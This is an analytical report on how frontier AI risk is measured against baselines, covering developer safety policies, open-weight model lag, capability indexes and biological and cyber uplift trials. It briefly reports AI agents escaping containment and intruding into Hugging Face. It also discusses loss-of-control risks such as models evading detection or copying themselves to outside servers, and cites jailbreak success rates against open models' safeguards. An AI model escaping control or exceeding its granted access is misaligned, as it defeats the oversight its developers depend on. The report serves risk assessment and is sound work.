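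Meta has moved furthest from a strict counterfactual. Under its old test, two rival models that could each enable the same attack would both have fallen outside the critical category, because an attacker could have used either one. The new test is closer to the "materially contribute" standard in the California and New York laws. Meta still tests a group of comparable models, but it now reports the results as context.

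Anthropic's change is harder to classify. The company describes its previous policy as a commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, although that policy contained the clause in the table. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The clause is gone, but comparison with competitors now shapes the whole policy. Anthropic has accepted some duties that the old clause did not impose. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve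 the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution is limited. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptable.

Some policies don't make their baseline clear. In its 2025 framework, Amazon measured uplift over "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Those tools could well include other companies' chatbots, but a reader can't tell whether Amazon counts them.

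### How ten small increases become a large one

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviews the companies' policies and finds this kind of inconsistency across them. It warns mainly about a shift towards post-AI baselines. If developers always compare a new model with the most dangerous ones already available, each release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

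Suppose the chance of some catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and each new release raises it by 10 per cent relative to the release before. The chance is 1.1 per cent after one release and 1.21 per cent after two. After ten it is about 2.6 per cent, although no single release added more than a quarter of a percentage point.

A company that rejected any model more than 15 per cent riskier than the last would approve all ten, while one that rejected any model that took the risk above twice its original level would reject the eighth, which raises the chance to 2.14 per cent. More frequent releases make the first rule even less effective, because the same total increase spread over twenty releases comes to less than 5 per cent each time. Five companies that each release two models a year could produce that total increase in twelve months, if each model builds on the highest level of risk so far.

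This can happen even if all ten measurements are correct. The increases add up to the full amount, but nobody is responsible for adding them. In practice the measurements would probably also be noisy, and studies too small to detect a 10 per cent difference could find "no significant increase" ten times in a row.

A baseline with a fixed date doesn't drift as new models appear, whether or not it includes AI. Anthropic's example, the best models of 2023, does include AI. The ICML paper gives "2023-level technology" as an example of a pre-AI baseline, even though GPT-4 came out that year. However, a fixed baseline becomes less informative about the newest model over time. By late 2026, a comparison with the tools of 2021 mostly measures five years of progress by the whole industry.

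The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last is the hardest because no single company is responsible for all of the risk.

### When a competitor lowers its safeguards

The competitor clauses use the same reasoning as the European Code's security exemption, but in their case the model already available may be a careless company's product instead of a free download.

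Williams and colleagues first raise a practical difficulty. The company has to judge how capable the other model is, how good that model's safeguards are, and whether relaxing the company's own safeguards would raise the total risk. Companies struggle to judge capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A competitor's model is harder to assess because the competitor may keep some of its safeguards confidential. Overestimating the other model's abilities or underestimating its safeguards would push a company towards relaxing its own, as would commercial incentives.

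Even with a correct assessment of the competitor, the argument works for misuse only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Attackers may instead stay with the best-known product, or use one model for a step that the other does badly. An investigator has to check the same conditions before concluding that an attack would have happened anyway, because the attacker might not have found or used an equally capable model even if one existed.

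The argument is even weaker for accidents, because the number of accidents depends on the number of users. Suppose one company's chatbot has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful health advice to one in 10,000 of them each year, or 1,000 people. A second company's chatbot has 30 million users and one-tenth the rate, so it harms 300. If the second company relaxes its safeguards until its rate is nine-tenths of its competitor's, it harms 2,700 people and the total rises from 1,300 to 3,700, even though it is still the more protective of the two. This objection applies more to the general reasoning than to the current clauses, because OpenAI's clause covers only biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities, and the Google DeepMind wording in the table applies to misuse.

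The example shows why OpenAI needs its condition about overall risk. Its promise to stay more protective than the competitor is modest, because a company that blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests could drop to 51 per cent if the competitor blocks only 50. The promise stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it leaves the least careful developer with a good deal of influence over the others. Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode. One careless company could cause the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or many companies could make small reductions that nobody notices, as with the ten releases.

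### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether when lives are at stake. If two factories on a river each dump enough solvent to poison the town downstream, either owner can prove that the water would be undrinkable even if their own factory closed. Few people would say this entitles the owner to keep dumping, and a regulator who accepted the argument from one owner would have to accept it from the other. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where a regulator would hardly let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

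The arithmetic makes this objection stronger, because a developer can look better on a marginal measure when its competitors are more dangerous. Suppose three developers each have an independent chance of causing the same catastrophe. If each chance is 1 per cent, the third developer raises the total from 1.99 to 2.97 per cent, so its marginal risk is nearly as large as its own risk. If each chance is 80 per cent, the third developer raises the total from 96 to 99.2 per cent, so its marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points.

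A baseline measures a difference and does not settle what is permissible. If two factories each pollute the water enough to make it undrinkable, closing one will not make it drinkable. Whether the owner of that factory may keep dumping is a separate question, which depends on what people owe each other and on what would happen if both factories stopped. Similarly, an investigator can find that a harm was not frontier-specific without excusing the company whose model contributed to it.

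That seems a complete defence of the investigator, but it is a weaker defence of a company, because the company uses the measurement to decide what it may do. When Google DeepMind lists other models' capabilities and safeguards among its grounds for accepting a risk, it must also argue why they should count.

Anthropic offers such an argument. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument could be right, but it depends heavily on which risks count as unavoidable, since Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It is doubtful how many of those risks are unavoidable, because other companies' releases are partly a response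 to competition and governments can restrict them. A company that relies on the argument should therefore be trying to change the situation, and the policy partly reflects this by requiring Anthropic to report what it has done to encourage regulation. Evidence about how competitors would react to a pause would help more, but it is much harder to get than a benchmark score.

### Loss of control

The usual comparisons apply to harms that people could attempt without AI, such as poisoning water or breaking into computers. But a model cannot escape its developer's control in a world without models, so the pre-AI risk of that harm is zero. The first model of any kind would therefore look like an infinite increase in risk, and the uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed would have a denominator of zero. The Frontier Model Forum describes threats from advanced autonomous behaviour as novel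 and says that methods for assessing them are still developing.

Human performance can provide some of the missing baselines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model in the middle of its three loss-of-control tiers if its impact is broadly equivalent to that of an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and it can reliably evade detection. This compares ability, and a model could match an expert without being at all likely to cause harm. Risk can be compared where AI agents do jobs that people used to do. Every AI company already runs some risk that an engineer will sabotage its systems, so it can ask whether an agent with the same access is more likely to do so. No human baseline exists for the risk that a model copies itself onto outside servers.

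An earlier model is often a more useful baseline than no AI. The Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents would not have happened without AI, but that doesn't show whether it required a frontier model. To find out, an investigator would ask whether an older model with the same tools and the same gaps in its containment would also have escaped.

Competitors' models are a particularly poor baseline for loss-of-control risk. The argument that one model replaces another depends on a person choosing between them. A terrorist who has one good model may not need a second, but nobody chooses which model will escape. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model carries a 1 per cent chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models could double that chance, and escaped models might also make each other's behaviour worse. Google DeepMind's framework is partly consistent with this. Its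 deployment test for models with dangerous misuse capabilities mentions other companies' safeguards, but the corresponding test for models that could speed up AI research does not. The framework still allows comparison with other companies' security in both cases.

When AI speeds up AI research, an investigator also has to choose whether to compare the present with the past or with what would have happened without AI. One way for a model to cross Anthropic's threshold is for AI to plausibly cause a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools have kept it at the old pace. The pace is then the same as in the past, but double what it would have been without AI. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count such a case as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. Comparing with the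 past is defensible for a company looking for the start of an acceleration, but it would be wrong for an investigator who wants to know what AI contributed.

### A rule of practice

Evaluators and investigators should report at least two baselines, date them, and fix them before seeing the results. One baseline should keep the same date across reports, so that small increases can't accumulate unnoticed. The other should contain the best tools the actors could have used at the time of the test or the harm, because this comparison isolates frontier-specific risk. For loss of control, the baselines can instead be an earlier model and, where one exists, a person with the same access. A company that wants to rely on a competitor's model can report that comparison too, but not instead of these.

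Dating a baseline means naming the models and versions, the tools that came with them, and the day they were available, because "the best open-weight model" may refer to a different model within weeks.

Fixing the baselines in advance matters because a single test can support many different claims. In the opening example, someone who had already seen the results could pick any increase from one to thirty-five and defend the choice. Incident investigators already know what the harm was, but they can still write down the comparison models before rerunning anything. If a stronger open model comes out in the meantime, they can add it and label it as an extra comparison. For the laboratory task, a usable report would state that on 1 December 2026, 40 of 100 novices succeeded with the new model, 20 with the best model of 2023, and 32 with the best open-weight model they could download that day.

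## Establishing what was already widely available

To compare a model with the best tools people already had, an investigator has to find out which tools were available on the day of the harm. Today's rankings are a poor guide because they can include models released since then. For example, GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in August 2026, so attackers in July couldn't have used it, even if it ranks highly when someone investigates in October.

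### Building a dated record

The investigator needs a table with a row for every model that could plausibly have replaced the one in question. The columns cover when each model became available, how well it does on tasks close to the harmful one, its safeguards, price, and hardware requirements, and who could use it.

One release can involve several dates. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, but only selected security partners could use it at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how wider access came next and the weights last. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just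 erased America's AI lead* (2026). Between those dates, people could use Kimi K3 through Moonshot but couldn't run a private copy.

Scores should preferably come from someone other than the developer. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2, its June model, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Small differences in score between assessments mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in that assessment on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about attacking the software behind the Chrome browser, and 24 per cent in a joint assessment that CAISI published later that month with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

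The record also has to state whether the testers left the safeguards on. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of closed US models to measure their full capability, so an ordinary customer would get less help than the scores suggest. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model themselves, though they may not need to. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it in developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of a software flaw. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer Z.ai, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

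Prices vary widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts one long attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hardware can be a bigger obstacle than price. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, nearly ninety times what a good laptop has. This only stops people who need a private copy, because anyone else can rent access. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists coding plans for GLM-5.2 from $12.60 a month.

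### How an index turns many benchmarks into one scale

Nobody has tested every model on every task, so investigators often have to fall back on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The usual method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and in the simple version that CAISI uses, the chance that the model succeeds is

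p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent.

The formula can compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A solved 50 per cent of benchmark 1 and 73 per cent of benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 is one unit easier. Model B took only benchmark 2 and solved 50 per cent of it, so B is one unit weaker than A. The formula predicts that B would solve about 27 per cent of benchmark 1. With dozens of models, a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once.

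The research group Epoch AI uses this kind of method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, as set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The size of a point on the index is arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scored everything else relative to them. A point on Epoch's scale therefore differs from a point on CAISI's, where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

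An open model's lag in months is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this rule to another index and finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier.

Epoch AI's scores allow the same calculation. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. If no other closed model reached 151.6 sooner, the lag is five months.

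Comparing Kimi K2.6 with the best current model can suggest a longer lag. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, nearly 8 points higher. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about six and a half months of progress at that pace. The lag by release date is shorter partly because Gemini 3 Pro scored above 151.6, so that measure treats Kimi K2.6 as matching a slightly better model. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, although some of that error probably affects all models alike and matters less when comparing them.

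### Estimates of the lag

In its latest general estimate, from 29 May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

The latest cyber estimate is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out four to seven months before it. The two estimates rest on different tests, so they aren't good evidence that the gap widened between July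 and October.

Even for a single model, the lag depends on the tasks. The general figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro in the table comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months | CAISI, reported by Digital Watch |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
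| GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber, several benchmarks combined | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |

DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were both further behind in general than on narrow cyber tasks. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on a long simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has fewer network exercises. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

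A lag also needs a starting date. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Counting back from Epoch's October publication instead gives March or April, a range that includes the announcement. An investigator who copies the lag without the starting date could wrongly conclude that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest jumps in cyber capability so far.

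### Why an average lag can mislead

Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. A capability that closed models had four months before a harm therefore may not have been widely available when the harm occurred.

Progress is also uneven across tasks. Axios reported that Kimi K3 beat two leading US models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of front-end coding, which produces the visible part of websites. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2, and never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Someone who relied on the coding ranking would have wrongly concluded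 that a model with frontier-level hacking ability was about to become available to download.

Some benchmarks are too easy to show a gap between models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 93, but on ExploitBench GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview scored 57. An index that gives much weight to easy benchmarks will understate the gap between the models on harder ones like ExploitBench.

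After a sudden jump in capability, an older model might still be an adequate substitute for one part of an attack but not another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The jump was clear in developing exploits but much less so in finding the flaws, and the size of the practical advance is still in dispute.

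Past lags are little help in predicting when open models will catch up after a jump. A lag can be measured only once an open model has reached the same level, and until then the investigator knows only how long the wait has been so far. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Another jump has happened since. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Investigators can infer very little from the October estimate of six to seven months about when a downloadable model will be able to do the same.

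### Available to whom

A model may exist for months before most people can use it. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Criminals outside that programme could not use the model, so including it in the baseline would make a frontier-specific harm look like a general AI harm. Epoch AI made a similar point in July about the highest level of cyber capability, which was available only through OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes.

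Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse open-weight models into four groups, which also work well for deciding what belongs in a baseline:

- Ordinary users don't alter a model, so they have hosted services, ready-made software and published tricks for getting past safeguards.
- Skilled developers can also adjust a model with public tools, on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build agents around it.
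- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's own team.

A state agency in the last group may also have human specialists who can do the job without AI. One group can also give another access to a model it didn't have before. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, and from then on ordinary users can download it. The record should therefore give altered versions their own rows and dates.

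Whether a capability is available to someone depends on money as well as skill. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack from fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users, using about $1,000 of computing. Criminal gangs can easily afford that, but it is probably too expensive for a curious teenager.

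A better harness, the software around a model, can make an older model more capable. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder bug-finding tasks, but that a good harness closed most of the difference. More training can have a similar effect. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every gain in GLM-5.3 to further training of the base model it had already used for GLM-5.2. An investigator should therefore list combinations of model and harness, and check that both existed by the date of the harm.

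### A worked record for an imaginary intrusion

In a hypothetical attack on 20 July 2026, two criminals with a foothold in a small company's poorly defended network use a closed frontier model to take over the rest of it. They can program and rent servers, and they have found a way around the model's safeguards, but they have no special access to any AI company. The closest published test is AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In this example, the model has completed that test in 7 of 10 attempts.

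| Possible substitute | Open to these two from | Result on The Last Ones | Cost per attempt | In the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Step 11 on average | About $46 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 through Moonshot | 16 July | Step 17 on average, 1 success in 10 | Not yet known | Yes |
| Kimi K3, private copy | 27 July, as planned | Same model | Not yet known | No |
| GLM-5.3 | After 14 August | Not yet known | Not yet known | No |
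| Mythos Preview | Not open to them | Has completed it | Irrelevant | No |

The best substitute is Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with seven of ten for the model they used. A full takeover would have been clearly less likely without the frontier model, so the provisional verdict is that the harm was frontier-specific.

The case for that verdict would have been stronger on 10 July, before Kimi K3 came out. By mid-September the verdict would have been open again, because the baseline would have to include GLM-5.3, for which there is no result yet. If the criminals had only reached the equivalent of step 11, the verdict would be the opposite, because GLM-5.2 could have got them that far in an average run.

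The number of attempts could also change the verdict. If one attempt in ten succeeds, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If the two had many similar targets and could fail without anyone noticing, Kimi K3 might have worked nearly as well for them. The investigators also need to find out whether an existing public harness would have improved Kimi K3's chances, and whether the company had active defenders, which the simulation lacks.

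Who the intruders were could matter most. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the simulated attack, so a state agency with a few such experts could have taken over the network within days without using any model.

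## Measuring the added effect in controlled trials

A dated record can show that a weaker model was available, but the model's benchmark scores don't show how far people would have got with it. People misread answers, ask the wrong questions and give up. An uplift trial tests this directly by having some people attempt a task with a model and others without one. Most published trials concern biological weapons, and most compare AI with web search. The few that include a weaker model are small.

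### How a trial works

Researchers first decide whom the participants should represent. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) wanted participants who resembled attackers with a little technical training. The study, which Amazon ran with the firm Nemesys Insights, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants in the biological part needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but could not have finished a degree in the field. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon.

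A controlled trial randomly assigns participants to groups, called arms, that differ only in the tools they have. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in results too large to be chance should come from the tools. Comparing an arm that has a frontier model with one that has web search measures AI uplift. To measure frontier uplift, the trial needs another arm with a widely available model.

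Everyone then attempts the same task within the same time limit. Researchers can't ask people to make a weapon, so they use a proxy, a safe task that calls for similar skills. The proxy is usually a written plan that nobody will carry out, but it can also be a set of difficult questions or laboratory work with a harmless virus.

Graders score the results without knowing which arm each one came from. In Amazon's study, at least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security rated each plan, and another expert joined when their scores were too far apart.

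Finally, researchers compare the arms by subtracting one success rate from another or dividing one by the other. The two measures can rank results differently. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent triples the success rate but adds two successes per hundred attempts, while a rise from 40 to 80 per cent doubles it and adds forty. The comparison group's success rate also limits the ratio, which cannot exceed 2.5 if that group succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A trial should therefore report both measures and the success rate in every arm.

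### A worked example with three arms

Suppose 150 people attempt a proxy task, 50 in each of three arms. Ten succeed with web search (20 per cent), 20 with a widely available model (40 per cent) and 26 with a frontier model (52 per cent).

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model against web search (AI uplift) | 32 points | About 14 to 50 | 2.6 |
| Widely available model against web search | 20 points | About 2 to 38 | 2.0 |
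| Frontier model against widely available model (frontier uplift) | 12 points | About −7 to 31 | 1.3 |

The interval shows the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For arms of n people with success rates p₁ and p₂, it is the observed difference plus or minus

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For frontier uplift this comes to 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48/50 + 0.40 × 0.60/50), or about 19 points either way.

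The trial shows that the frontier model helps people more than web search does, since the whole interval for AI uplift is above zero. It doesn't show that the frontier model helps more than the widely available one, because the 12-point gap between the two models comes from six people and could easily be due to chance.

Reporting that the frontier model adds nothing would be just as wrong, because the interval runs up to 31 points and a trial of this size would detect a true 12-point difference only about 22 per cent of the time. A developer could report "no statistically significant increase over existing models", which would be accurate but would mislead almost every reader.

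To detect a 12-point difference with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the difference is real, researchers need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.12² ≈ 270 people per arm.

That is more than five times as many as in the example. Measuring frontier uplift usually takes more people than measuring AI uplift because the effect is usually smaller, and halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

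Stricter standards raise the number further. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95 per cent power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts the standards of older experimental fields, sets the significance level for new causal claims at 0.5 per cent instead of the usual 5 per cent.

| Significance level | People per arm for 80% power | People per arm for 95% power |
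|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 270 | About 445 |
| 0.5% | About 460 | About 680 |

The recommendations to raise power and to use a stricter significance level conflict when the number of participants is fixed, because a stricter level lowers power. Higher power suits a test before release, while the stricter level suits a trial used to blame a particular model for a harm.

To show that a model adds little, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. If the frontier model in the example adds nothing, a trial needs about 410 people per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 10-point difference. No published trial of biological uplift is close to that size.

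### Trials that compare AI with web search

The first trials found no clear effect. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, reported a trial in which fifteen teams planned attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Plans from the teams with AI scored 0.94 times as high as the others in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, a difference well within what chance could produce. OpenAI's 2024 trial of 100 participants, 25 in each condition, had a ratio of 1.15, which was not statistically significant either.

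Both trials are now mainly of historical interest. As Gupta and colleagues note, the RAND trial tested models as they were in the summer of 2023. Neither trial had a weaker-model arm, so they measured only AI uplift. They were also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Amazon's study was much larger. One group planned an attack without ever having the model, another had it from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one. They counted a gain as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared in both comparisons.

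Only the radiological plans met that standard. After Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Nobody in the study spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so some of the measured improvement from revision may have come from the extra day. Extra time alone still couldn't produce a positive finding, because the study required a gain in both comparisons. However, that requirement makes it easier to miss a real effect, as does the Bonferroni correction, which tightens the significance level to allow for many comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks in safety studies. The findings of no material uplift in the other three fields are therefore weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests.

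The comparison group had an ordinary search engine, so this result also measures only AI uplift. A free chatbot might have given much the same help with the radiological plans.

### The same models at a desk and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 gave novices largely the same models and reached strikingly different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and just over 17 per cent with AI. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent.

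The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 5 per cent success rate means odds of 1 to 19, and a 17 per cent rate means odds of about 1 to 5. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points, or a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large effect.

Assignment was only partly random. The 47 participants with a scientific background were randomly assigned to have AI or not, but the ten without that background alternated between the two conditions in a fixed pattern.

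The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial that Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks, including growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Participants knew the goals but received no protocols. One arm could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Couriers mixed the two arms' samples so that the people assessing them couldn't tell who had used AI.

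Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting completions by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised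 success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

Differences between the participants and between the tasks could both explain why AI helped so much more at a desk, but the type of task is probably the main reason. Participants can copy a model's answer to a question, but they must keep cells sterile themselves. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

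Both studies put all their AI models into one arm, so neither isolates the uplift from frontier models. A participant who succeeded with the help of OpenAI's o3 might have done as well with an older model, but neither study tested this.

### Trials that include a weaker model

Anthropic has come closest to testing frontier uplift, although it designed its trials mainly to measure AI uplift. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten contractors. One group had basic internet resources, and the model-assisted participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

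According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, the internet-only group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio of about 2.5 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the company considered it close enough to help justify stricter protections.

Vaccaro and colleagues also list results for weaker models in this trial and in a later one where participants worked on reconstructing a virus. Dividing the newest model's ratio by a weaker model's ratio roughly measures what the newer model added.

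| Trial | Newest model | Weaker model | Newest divided by weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plan, May 2025 | Opus 4: 2.5 | Sonnet 4: 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Acquisition plan, May 2025 | Opus 4: 2.5 | Sonnet 3.7: 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Virus reconstruction, November 2025 | Opus 4.5: 1.97 | Opus 4: 1.82 | 1.1 |
| Virus reconstruction, November 2025 | Opus 4.5: 1.97 | Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 | 1.5 |

Sonnet 4 came out alongside Opus 4, so comparing them measures the difference between two new models. Sonnet 3.7 is closer to a widely available baseline because customers had been using it since February 2025, but the trial used a version without the public version's safeguards.

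Opus 4's advantage over web search was statistically significant and Sonnet 4's was not, but only a direct comparison of the two models can test whether Opus 4 was significantly better than Sonnet 4. With eight to ten people per group, that comparison would detect only a large difference.

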